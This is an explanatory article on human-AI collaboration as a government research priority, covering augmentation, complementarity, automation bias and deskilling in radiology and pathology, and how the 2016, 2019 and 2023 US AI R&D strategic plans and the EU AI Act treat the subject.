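# Human-AI collaboration as a government research priority, and whether it augments or deskills people

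## What is human-AI collaboration, and how can its success be measured?

Human-AI collaboration is work in which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to one task, and in which the person can affect the outcome. Military researchers and human-factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, often call it "human-AI teaming", meaning that the AI is a member of the team and not only a tool. Since 2016, the United States has listed human-AI collaboration as a research area separate from making AI more capable, and other governments have made similar choices. The case for doing so depends on both how well people perform with an AI and how well they can still perform without it, and one can improve while the other declines.

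Medical imaging is a convenient example because it already uses so much AI. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices with US approval were for radiology, and that physicians still make the diagnoses. One such system looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. The patient has a CT scan with a dye that turns the vessels white, and a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sections for dark gaps. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes how the AI processes each scan on arrival. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious region. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. The radiologist then reads the scan and signs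 the report, and can dismiss an alert or report a clot that the AI missed.

Full automation drops that last step. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease, and no specialist checked its readings on the spot. Hospitals can often choose how AI and doctors share the work. For breast screening, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three options: the AI can replace one of the two radiologists who would otherwise each read the scan, sort scans by how likely they are to show cancer, or advise a radiologist who is reading. All three keep a person in the process, but it is only collaboration if that person can affect the result. A doctor who signs AI-written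 reports with no time to open the scans has little effect on it, so the process is effectively automated.

### Augmentation, complementarity and unassisted performance

Suppose a radiologist working alone reads 80 of 100 scans correctly. The AI alone reads 90 correctly, and the radiologist with the AI reads 86. After a year, the hospital switches the AI off for a week, and the radiologist reads 75 of 100 similar scans correctly. These numbers are invented but plausible.

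Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it. The radiologist's score rose from 80 to 86 with AI, so the system succeeds on this measure. Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. The AI alone scored 90, so the system fails here, because the two together read four fewer cases correctly than the AI did alone. Unassisted performance is how well the person does the task when the AI is taken away. It fell from 80 to 75, so the system fails on this measure too. A hospital that checked only for augmentation would accurately report a success but miss both failures.

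Let H be the score of the human alone, A the score of the AI alone and T the score of the two together. Augmentation requires T > H. Complementarity requires T > max(H, A), a harder test because the team must also outscore the AI alone. Neither T nor A measures unassisted performance. To learn how AI use affects it, researchers must compare H before and after a period of working with AI, or compare H between people who had the AI and similar people who did not.

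Experiments produce both patterns. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which uses the term "synergy" for complementarity, discusses an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In two of them, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is augmentation without complementarity. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is both augmentation and complementarity.

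The right measure depends on the alternative to collaboration. If law, ethics or safety rules out letting the AI act alone, augmentation is a reasonable goal, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. If the AI could do the job alone, complementarity is needed to justify the doctor's time. The doctor's unassisted performance matters if the AI may be unavailable or if the doctor is supposed to notice its mistakes.

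Researchers have not studied the three equally. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI from 420 papers. They found 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people alone, but only 171 that also allowed a comparison with the AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The pooled figures don't measure learning or the retention of skill. Largely for this reason, Sánchez argues that evaluations of diagnostic AI should measure clinicians both with and without it.

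All of these scores also require a way to tell which readings are correct, but most chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, therefore measured the accuracy of radiologists and AI as agreement with the pooled judgment of five experienced specialists.

### Following advice and rejecting it

When a team scores below its AI, the person has usually accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, as when a radiologist reports a clot that the AI marked but that is not there. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, such as an alert about a real clot, and the same radiologist can make both mistakes in one day.

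Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it, which leads to overreliance. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher share than a system in clinical use would get wrong, so the size of the effect in ordinary practice is uncertain. A missing alert can also mislead. Ten British breast-screening readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers an AI had failed to mark when they worked unaided, but 39% when they worked with the AI.

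Experience may protect people from automation bias more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested readers on brain scans where the AI raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. The rate for very experienced readers did not change. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

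The opposite tendency, underreliance, has several names. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, uses "algorithmic aversion" for rejecting information because it comes from an algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation neglect" when a doctor gives the AI's information too little weight relative to the doctor's own, and "automation bias" when the doctor gives it too much. The 227 radiologists in their study showed automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same X-ray. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but having it did not improve their average accuracy, so underreliance is not obviously safer than overreliance.

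Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability on the case at hand. A radiologist has calibrated trust if she has found that the AI does well on large clots and badly on blurred images, and relies on it accordingly. Calibration is difficult to observe from outside. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have gradually started deferring to them. Either would raise the rate of agreement, so telling them apart requires knowing, case by case, whether the radiologist or the AI was correct.

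Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next, well enough to take over. For example, a pilot using autopilot has situation awareness if they know, before the autopilot disconnects, which mode it is in and at what altitude it will level off.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Cognitive offloading is handing mental work to a tool, as when a driver follows a navigation app or a radiologist lets software estimate the volume of a tumor. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that offloading generally improves the immediate result but weakens unaided memory and skill for whatever people hand over. They also cite reviews of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills, so offloading need not do harm.

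Deskilling is the loss of a skill through relying on AI. For example, a radiologist who once found small clots unaided may now miss them when the software is down. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. *AI In Dental Education* gives the example of students who have AI interpret dental X-rays before trying it themselves, and may graduate unable to interpret them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing these two risks together, along with "mis-skilling", which is learning something false from the AI's errors.

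Deskilling is easier to detect than never-skilling, because researchers can compare a person's score with an earlier one. A trainee who never learned to read scans has no earlier score, so researchers need a comparison group that trained without AI. This may be part of why there is not yet any direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees, a gap noted in *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026). Never-skilling is not always harmful. The paper repeats the example of surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread, never learned to operate without it, and do not need to.

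### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The worry that automation erodes the skill it depends on is much older than today's AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial control rooms, with some examples from cockpits. Designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the remaining tasks. These are mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

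Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may handle the process like a novice. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than routine running. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often. They also lack what researchers now call situation awareness. Manual operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their turn at the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act quickly on an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

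Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. The operator is also expected to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though the plant uses the computer because it makes those decisions better than the operator does.

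Bainbridge also noted that the people monitoring automated plants at the time had learned the work by hand, but their successors would not have that background. She was describing never-skilling, though she didn't use the term. She argued that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, and called this perhaps the final irony. Her remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, simulator practice where that is impossible, and automatic systems that fail obviously.

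This reasoning draws on scattered studies, and not all of it applies to reading scans. A radiologist does not have to stabilize a runaway process within seconds, and Bainbridge granted that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. The loss of practice and the difficulty of monitoring apply more closely. In El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz describes doctors who must check every AI decision to catch the rare one that is wrong. A hospital in this position could find that AI helps its doctors read common scans while they get worse at reading the unusual ones the AI misreads. Average accuracy would barely reflect this decline because unusual scans are few.

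### How a government singles out a research area

A government that wants more research on such problems can make them a priority in a strategic plan, which it uses to tell agencies and researchers what it wants to know or build. In the US, the National AI R&D Strategic Plan sets goals for federally funded AI research.

For each budget reporting category, agencies report how much of their spending fits the definition, and the government publishes the total. The US category closest to human-AI collaboration is "Computing-Enabled Human Interaction, Communication, and Augmentation" (CHuman). Its total can rise because agencies spend more or because they reclassify projects they were already paying for.

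The Critical and Emerging Technologies list names the technologies that the White House judges important to US national security. Officials can refer to it when they decide what to promote or protect.

None of these appropriates funds by itself. In the United States, Congress appropriates funds in separate legislation, and agencies then divide what they receive among their programs. So a subject can appear in a plan, a reporting category and a list and still get little money.

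## Why did governments make it a research area of its own?

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The plan set seven priorities for federally funded AI research, in an order that was not meant to indicate importance. The first was long-term research on AI itself, and the second was methods for human-AI collaboration. A diagram in the plan shows these two as the areas of basic research that applications would draw on. Ethics, safety, datasets, standards and the workforce are in a row beneath, as foundations for all AI research. The plan therefore treated collaboration as a research area of its own rather than as a subject that should run through every project.

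### The argument in the 2016 plan

The drafters began by saying that they expected fully autonomous systems to matter in places such as the deep sea and deep space, but thought that people and AI working together would do best in many other settings, including disaster recovery and medical diagnosis, because their strengths are complementary. In the executive summary, they predicted that most AI systems would collaborate with people rather than replace them, and would perform best that way. They cited no experiment there to support this prediction.

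If the claim is right, someone has to work out how to combine people and AI, and the drafters thought the existing answers were too narrow. They called most of them "point solutions", which work only in one environment, on one platform and toward one goal. The system that flags blood clots for radiologists is an example. Its orange alerts and reordered queue help a doctor with a list of scans to read, but not a forecaster deciding whether to issue a tornado warning. Designing a new arrangement for every use does not scale, so the drafters wanted general methods. They recognized that specialized systems might each work better, while general ones take less effort to build and make it easier to switch between applications. They left researchers to explore that trade-off.

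To justify government funding, the drafters relied on a separate premise that they applied to the whole plan, that federal money should go where industry is unlikely to invest. They expected companies to keep increasing their spending on AI but to neglect some important research because it is a public good, meaning that others can benefit from it without paying. Suppose a company spends millions of dollars finding out why doctors ignore correct alerts. Its rivals can use the answer for free if the company publishes it, and everyone else has to repeat the work if it doesn't. This argument is standard economics, but the drafters did not apply it to human-AI collaboration in particular or show that companies were neglecting the subject.

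The drafters also complained that much AI research had aimed at matching or beating people on narrow tasks, and they saw a gap between what algorithms could do and what people could use. Poor design could make people trust a system too much or too little. The drafters borrowed design principles from engineering psychology, including one to keep operators trained, both in their general skills and in how the system works and fails. Bainbridge had recommended something similar in 1983. But the drafters treated maintaining skills as good practice, not as an open research question.

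The priority also suited the politics of the time. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* listed augmenting people instead of replacing them among the guiding ideas of the plan and its companion report. It also quoted President Obama as saying that most people were worried about whether a machine would take their job. A plan in which AI mostly collaborates with people offers reassurance about that. The forecast could still be right, but its political appeal is a reason to examine the evidence for it carefully.

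### The cancer-detection example

The closest thing to evidence in the 2016 plan is a box in the chapter on long-term research, about detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The AI had an error rate of 7.5%, a pathologist had 3.5%, and the two combined had 0.5%, which the plan presents as an 85% reduction in error. According to the caption, AI significantly reduced the pathologist's error rate. Most readers would probably picture a pathologist looking at a slide with the AI's markings on it.

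No pathologist did that. The figures come from *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2016), by Wang, Khosla and colleagues, who won the Camelyon16 competition. The organizers supplied 400 digital slides of lymph node tissue, 270 for training and 130 for testing. The team cut the training slides into millions of small squares and used them to train a neural network to tell tumor from normal tissue. The network produces a heat map of probable tumor for each new slide. A second model then uses features of the heat map, such as the share of the tissue it covers, to estimate the probability that the slide contains cancer.

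The organizers had a pathologist examine the test slides without the AI. The 0.5% comes from combining the pathologist's predictions with the AI's afterward, by a method that Wang and colleagues do not describe. If they chose how to weight the two after seeing the test results, the figure is optimistic.

The "error rates" also measure how often slides were ranked wrongly, not how often patients were misdiagnosed. The competition scored each entry by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen slide with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen slide without it. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. The AI scored 0.925, the pathologist 0.966 and the combination 0.995, and the error rates are these numbers subtracted from one. The AI therefore ranked a healthy slide above a cancerous one in 7.5% of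 such pairs. The number of patients it would misdiagnose depends on the score at which a hospital decides to call a slide cancerous. *Better Together*, a Harvard Medical School news release about the same work, also treats the AUC as the share of the time that the AI was accurate. The distinction matters little for the pathologist, who got about 4 of the 130 slides wrong, or 3%, which is close to the 3.4% error rate.

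Combining the predictions helped because the pathologist and the AI tended to make different mistakes. A textbook model shows how far this alone can go. Assume that each reader's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy slides and one for cancerous slides. Then AUC = Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z measures how far apart the curves are. If the two readers' errors are independent, the best weighted sum of their scores has

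z = √(z₁² + z₂²).

The AI's AUC corresponds to z₁ = 1.44 and the pathologist's to z₂ = 1.83. Together they give z = 2.33, or an AUC of 0.990. The expected "error rate" is therefore about 1%, even though neither reader learned from the other. The reported 0.5% is lower, but with only 130 slides the difference could easily be chance.

The example shows that the pathologist and the AI had different information, which makes complementarity possible, but not that a pathologist using the AI would achieve it. Unlike a formula, a person can rely too much or too little on the AI, as Agarwal and colleagues found with radiologists. Read literally, the pathology result supports having the doctor and the AI read each slide separately and then adding up their scores, which needs very little research on interfaces, training or trust. The drafters would have had a better argument if they had cited the gap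 between what such a formula achieves and what people achieve with the same AI.

The result also depended on the pathologist, who had no time limit and spent about 30 hours on the slides. Eleven other pathologists who read the same slides in about two hours, which is closer to routine practice, had an average AUC of only 0.81. The AI also improved quickly. By the time the competition closed in November 2016, a month after the plan came out, a second entry from the winning team had scored 0.994 without any pathologist. This was almost the same as the combination's 0.995, so a pathologist could add little to the AI's score on this test.

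Later experiments did give pathologists such tools, with encouraging results. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* describes one by Steiner and colleagues, in which six pathologists reviewed 70 slides with and without an algorithm that outlined suspicious regions. Pathologists using the algorithm were more accurate than either the pathologists or the algorithm alone, which is complementarity. They detected 91% of very small metastases with the algorithm and 83% without it, and the algorithm made them faster on slides containing these metastases. In *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection*, another six pathologists read 80 slides twice, two to three weeks apart. AI assistance cut their median time per slide from 161 to 111 seconds, although they took slightly longer on a few healthy slides.

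The 2016 drafters may well have been right about pathology, but these small experiments support their claim better than the evidence they chose. The experiments were too short to show whether pathologists get worse at reading slides unaided after years of using the tool.

The example also fits poorly with the argument about industry. The drafters presented it as research supported by National Institutes of Health grants, but two of the researchers, Khosla and Beck, disclosed in the paper that they had co-founded a company, PathAI. Public money may have been essential at the start, but private investment in this kind of tool soon followed.

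### What the 2019 and 2023 updates added

The Trump administration kept human-AI collaboration as a priority. The National Science and Technology Council's 2019 update, also titled *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), reprinted most of the 2016 text and added new material to each priority. For collaboration, the main addition was about the future of work. The 2016 plan had left AI's effects on jobs to a separate report by economists, but the 2019 plan described human-AI collaboration as both a challenge and an opportunity for work. It cited a National Science Foundation program on how people and intelligent technologies could work together while keeping workforce participation broad. It also cited weather forecasting, where human forecasters oversee an AI system's predictions of tornadoes and hurricanes and decide what to do with them.

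The sentence that sums up the priority also changed between 2016 and 2019, from a forecast that most AI systems would collaborate with people to a goal of learning how to create AI systems that "effectively complement and augment human capabilities". The goal is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on what most AI systems turn out to do.

Before writing the update, officials asked the public to comment on the 2016 plan. None of the nearly 50 responses called for removing a priority. That is some support for keeping collaboration on the list, but many of the respondents were researchers, research organizations and professional societies, who had little reason to want a shorter list. One was AAAI, a society of AI researchers with more than 3,000 members, which had picked human-AI collaboration as the emerging topic for its 2018 conference (AAAI, 2018).

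The argument about industry stayed in place. Lewis-Burke Associates' *White House Releases Updated Strategic Plan for AI R&D*, a summary on the website of the professional society for human-factors researchers, repeats that the plan covers areas industry is unlikely to address on its own. But the 2019 update also mentions that the private sector had already issued principles for effective human-AI collaboration, and cites guidelines from Microsoft. Although these guidelines are not a research program, they show that Microsoft was not ignoring the subject.

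The Biden administration published the next version, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). Officials had again asked for comments and received over 60. A majority referred to ethical, legal and societal questions or to safety and security, which had their own priorities in the plan. Many respondents also endorsed the existing structure, which included collaboration, but most did not write about collaboration itself. Human-factors research influenced the changes to the collaboration chapter more than the comments did.

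The biggest change is in how the drafters treated complementarity. In 2016 they assumed that people and AI have complementary strengths and that working together exploits them. By 2023 they described making the team significantly better as a "grand multidisciplinary challenge" for psychology, economics, decision science and human-factors engineering. They doubted that research on human teams would apply to teams that include an AI. For example, people expect a machine to respond the same way to the same input, but some AI systems do not. The drafters wanted researchers to record and replay failures to find out what went wrong. They also wanted studies of how interface design affects decisions, job satisfaction and "skill retention".

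The 2023 update added a warning about the most common safeguard, a "human in the loop" who reviews or approves what an AI system does. It says relying on this person is "not a universally effective method for catching errors" and may make a system look more robust or fair than it is. The drafters attributed this to "early research" without citing any, but there is evidence for it, such as the mammogram experiment described earlier.

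This warning makes a stronger case for the research area than anything in the 2016 plan. Adding a reviewer to a system costs money and reassures the public. If the reviewer doesn't catch the errors, the system is no safer and people may be less careful with it. Tests of the AI alone cannot reveal this problem, because it arises only when a person is using the system, so the drafters called for controlled experiments with end users. They noted, citing a US National Academies report, that little research had applied usability and human factors to AI teaming.

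### Military, Chinese and European reasons

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published that report, *Human-AI Teaming: State-of-the-Art and Research Needs*, in 2022 at the request of the Air Force Research Laboratory. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force best known for her work on situation awareness, chaired the committee. The committee reasoned that people have to oversee AI in military operations because conditions change quickly, opponents try to deceive, and AI systems can fail in situations that differ from their training data. But people lose situation awareness when a system does most of the work, and are slow to take over when it fails. The committee concluded that to oversee an AI well, people need to be able to understand and predict it, trust it to the right degree, make good decisions with its advice, and take control in time.

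This is close to Bainbridge's argument, applied to combat. It holds as long as the AI sometimes fails badly in situations that nobody tested, even if people and AI don't do better together on average. The argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable, but perhaps less in war than elsewhere, because an opponent will search for any remaining weaknesses.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, emphasized national strength and productivity instead in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017. The plan listed human-machine hybrid intelligence, which some translators call "hybrid enhanced intelligence", among the basic theories that Chinese researchers should develop, along with big-data intelligence and swarm intelligence. It treats AI as a focus of international competition and a new source of economic growth, and aims for China to be the world's main center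 of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council wanted an economy in which people and machines work together, and hybrid systems that learn and think at or above the human level. Because it was setting goals for industry as well as for researchers, it didn't need to show that companies would neglect the subject.

The European Union's main reason is that technology should serve people and respect their rights. Horizon Europe, the EU's research program for 2021 to 2027, includes a heading for the "human-centred and ethical development" of digital and industrial technologies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 turned part of this idea into law. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants and many AI-enabled medical devices. The overseer must be able to understand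 the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

The 2024 text made Article 14 apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring software, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

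Article 14 relies on human oversight, the safeguard that the US drafters had warned about a year earlier. It requires that oversight to be effective, so an overseer who approves everything would not satisfy it. But a doctor who knows all about automation bias can still follow a wrong suggestion. Companies that want to comply in more than name, and the regulators who check them, need to know which designs help people notice errors. They need this research even in areas where AI outperforms people, because the law still requires a person there.

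### Should it be separate?

One reason to keep human-AI collaboration separate is that it needs different research methods. A team building a more accurate model needs data and computing power, and can test the result on a benchmark in an afternoon. To find out whether people work well with the model, researchers have to recruit participants, set up a control group and sometimes follow both groups for years. Many computer scientists have no training in running such studies. If collaboration had to compete for the same grants as work on better models, reviewers with a background in AI might see it as slow and unoriginal. Making it a separate research area gives agencies a reason to fund it and to bring in psychologists.

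The public-goods argument is stronger for research on whether AI deskills people than for research on whether it speeds up their work. A company that sells diagnostic AI has good reason to find out whether its product makes doctors faster, because hospitals will pay for that. It has much less reason to find out whether doctors read scans worse on their own after three years with the product, because a bad result would hurt sales and rivals could quote a good one. A single hospital might want to know, but it has few doctors to follow and may not want to withhold the AI from some of them for comparison.

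Since 2016, it has become hard to maintain that industry is unlikely to invest in questions about interface design. Companies can now watch very large numbers of people use their AI products. They can show a new interface to a random half of their users and see within days what difference it makes. An academic experiment typically has a few hundred participants at most, and the model it tested may be out of date by the time the results are published.

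However, companies choose which of these results to publish. Their logs also record only what people do with a product, so adding more users would not show what those people can do without it. Few companies have a commercial reason to run the separate tests that would measure this.

The other objection is that a separate area may isolate the subject from the people who build AI. Researchers who receive a finished model can change how it presents its advice and how people learn to use it, but they usually cannot change which mistakes it makes or whether its stated confidence is accurate. In the pathology example, the whole gain came from the AI and the pathologist making different mistakes, which depends partly on how the developers trained the model. The 2019 update lists trust and explainability under five of its eight priorities, which illustrates how hard it is to keep the subject in one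 area.

Agencies could instead treat collaboration as a foundation for all AI research, as the 2016 drafters treated safety and ethics. They could require every project that builds an AI system for human use to test it with its intended users. This would reach developers earlier. The risk is that many teams would add a small user study at the end to satisfy the requirement, and nobody would run the long, expensive experiments. Agencies could also do both, requiring user tests from every project and funding the long experiments separately.

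The 2016 argument is weak as written. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did not outperform the better of the two alone, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast that most AI systems would perform best in collaboration. The cancer example did not test collaboration, and industry has since moved into the field. The 2023 argument is better because it rests on the fact that human oversight often fails and that only experiments with people can establish when. But it supports a narrower research area than the 2016 drafters had in mind. The government has good reason to pay for long studies of what people can do with and without AI, and for independent comparisons between products, but less reason to pay for better interfaces that companies would design anyway. If companies began to publish multi-year studies of how well their users perform unaided, much of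 the civilian case for a separate public program would disappear.

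## What does the research area cover?

US officials have divided human-AI collaboration into subareas in three ways. NITRD, the part of the National Science and Technology Council that coordinates research on computing and networks, drafted the 2016 plan and gave the subject four parts. The 2023 plan has five. CHuman, the budget reporting category, has three. Grouped by the problem they mainly address, the parts line up roughly as follows:

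| Problem | 2016 plan | 2023 plan | CHuman (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Human-aware algorithms; language processing | Science of teaming; trust | Human-computer collaboration |
| Human capability | Human augmentation | No separate part | Assistive and augmentative technology |
| Interface design | Visualization and interfaces | New ways of interacting | Human-computer interaction |
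| Measurement | No separate part | Models and metrics; understanding of human-AI systems | No separate part |

The four parts listed in 2016 are mostly technologies to build, such as displays and language systems. The 2019 update, *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan*, kept all four with almost the same wording. Most of the 2023 parts are research questions, such as what makes a team of people and AI successful. This fits the drafters' shift from assuming that people and AI complement each other to treating that as an open question, which only studies of people could answer.

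CHuman is broader than either plan. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) defines it as research that improves people's ability to interact with computing, communication and information technologies. The research need not involve AI, and it includes technology that helps people work with each other. Human-computer interaction covers designing and testing interfaces, including touch, gesture, voice, eye-tracking and connections to the brain. Human-computer collaboration covers decision support, software agents and virtual reality. Assistive and augmentative technology covers tools that extend people's thinking, senses or strength, which would include a powered exoskeleton.

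CHuman also leaves out part of the field. The supplement lists human-AI collaboration as one of six focus areas in a separate AI category, and human-robot teaming under robotics. An agency that pays for a robot to assist surgeons could plausibly report it under CHuman, AI or robotics, so CHuman's budget is a poor measure of spending on human-AI collaboration.

### Three roles for AI

The 2016 plan describes three roles that AI typically has when it works with people. It may work alongside a person, doing peripheral tasks such as retrieving information or making predictions while the person decides. It may help when the person is overloaded, as with automated medical diagnosis or an aircraft's ground proximity warning, which alerts pilots who are flying too close to the terrain. Or it may act in place of a person where people are too slow, too limited or in danger, as with complex calculations,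 work in toxic environments, and split-second responses in the control room of a nuclear reactor.

These roles are hard to apply to real systems because "under overload" describes when the AI acts, while the other two describe what it does. The system that flags blood clots processes every scan, whether or not the radiologist is busy. It fills both of the other roles, since it produces a heat map alongside her own prediction and reorders her queue in place of a person. An AI that acts in place of a person is a collaborator only if someone can still set its goals or stop it.

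The 2023 document repeated the three roles, then argued that researchers had to go beyond them and stop modeling the person only as an operator. A fixed role settles who does what at the start of a task, but not what should happen when conditions change. The document called for AI "teammates" that adapt to the person's state, anticipate the person's abilities and intentions, and apply what they have learned to new situations. Such an AI might notice that a radiologist is tired at the end of a shift and start offering second opinions on scans she usually reads alone.

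The National Science Foundation (NSF) is now funding work on this idea through its AI Institute for Human-AI Cooperation. The institute has $21.5 million for five years and has been operating since mid-July, according to Delaware Public Media's *UD launches labs to advance human-AI cooperation to support decision making* (2026). The University of Delaware leads it with four other universities. The institute's director, Cathy Wu, told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) that it aims to turn AI into an "adaptive teammate".

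The institute works on health care, particularly physical therapy. A therapist whose patient has had a stroke must choose exercises and adjust them as the patient recovers. The AI would compare the patient with similar patients and suggest treatments. WHYY's *University of Delaware launches ‘human-centered’ AI institute* describes a plan to build "digital twins", computer models of patients that researchers can use to test a treatment before recommending it to a patient. An early priority is nervous system disorders, such as Parkinson's disease. The institute is too new to have results, but five years of funding and direct access to working therapists would let it test how they perform with and without the AI.

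An adaptive teammate could also be harder to work with. The National Academies committee concluded in 2022 that people need to be able to predict an AI to oversee it, and an AI that keeps adjusting to its user is harder to predict. This matters more when people have less time to respond. A physical therapist can spend a day considering an odd recommendation and ask a colleague, but a pilot may have seconds. The teammate idea therefore looks more promising in clinics than in cockpits, at least until someone shows that people can keep track of a system that changes as they use it.

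### Communication

An AI has to work out what a person is trying to do before it can help. The 2016 drafters described several levels at which it might do this. The simplest system registers only that the user rejected a suggestion. A more capable one takes the user's past actions into account. The most ambitious would infer the user's intentions from an accurate model of how people think.

Suppose a radiologist dismisses an alert about a clot. A simple system records the rejection. A system that remembers her earlier readings may detect that she usually dismisses alerts about very small vessels. Only a system with a good model of her reasoning could tell whether she thinks there is no clot or thinks the clot is too small to treat. The AI should perhaps show its evidence again if she thinks there is no clot, but that would waste her time if she thinks the clot is too small to treat.

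The AI also has to decide when to interrupt. The 2016 drafters asked for "interruption models" that would let a system break in only when necessary and appropriate, but did not specify one. A simple rule from decision theory shows what such a model has to estimate. The AI should interrupt if

p × h × L > c,

where p is the probability that the person is about to make a mistake, h is the probability that they will heed a warning, L is the cost of the mistake and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose the mistake would waste an hour and an interruption costs two minutes of concentration. If people always heed warnings, the AI should interrupt whenever p is above 2/60, or about 3%.

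With such a low threshold, many warnings will be false alarms, and people will start to ignore them. If they ignore half, h falls to 0.5 and the threshold doubles to about 7%. An AI that warns too readily therefore makes its later warnings less useful. The harm from interrupting also changes from minute to minute. A pilot can easily spare attention while cruising but not while landing, so the AI has to detect what the pilot is doing as well as whether something is wrong.

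Language was the other communication problem in 2016. Computers could transcribe fluent English in a quiet room, but the drafters reported that computers could not handle background noise, heavy accents, children's speech or sign languages. The drafters wanted systems that could hold a conversation in real time, infer the speaker's goals, use a suitable tone and correct misunderstandings.

Their example of success was the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research. DARPA wanted military decisions to be faster and better. It also wanted command centers to need fewer staff, so that they could be smaller, more mobile and less vulnerable. PAL therefore set out to augment commanders partly by doing work that their staff had done.

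SRI, a California research institute, led one component, called CALO. More than 300 researchers from 22 institutions worked on the five-year project, according to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*. They tried to build an assistant that could learn from experience, follow commands, explain its actions and cope with surprises. HuffPost put the Defense Department's spending at $150 million and described a helper for office computers that watched its user to learn things such as which people and projects mattered to her work. One PAL tool could learn a reusable procedure from a single demonstration. The Army built this technology into Command Post of the Future, a system that shows different streams of information on one display.

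PAL is much better known for Siri. SRI spun off a company in 2007 to bring the technology to consumers, and Apple bought the company in 2010 and built Siri into the iPhone 4S the following year. The 2016 drafters wrote that the company was a response to DARPA's encouragement. HuffPost noted that a consumer assistant had not been the project's mission, and SRI's *Siri* credits joint work with EPFL, a Swiss university, and mentions $24 million in private financing. Federal money clearly helped start a new kind of product, though it was not the only cause. But commercial success doesn't show that people working with PAL performed better. DARPA says the Army system led to more timely decisions but gives no measurements.

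The 2023 plan no longer has a separate part on language processing in its collaboration chapter. It discusses language models such as GPT-4 in the chapter on long-term research, which calls for work on fabricated answers, bias, privacy and security. The plan doesn't explain the change, but companies had by then built systems that converse fluently, so there was less reason to make fluent conversation a federal goal. The new location has a drawback, because although a fabricated answer is a fault in the model, the harm it does depends on whether the user notices it, which is a question about collaboration.

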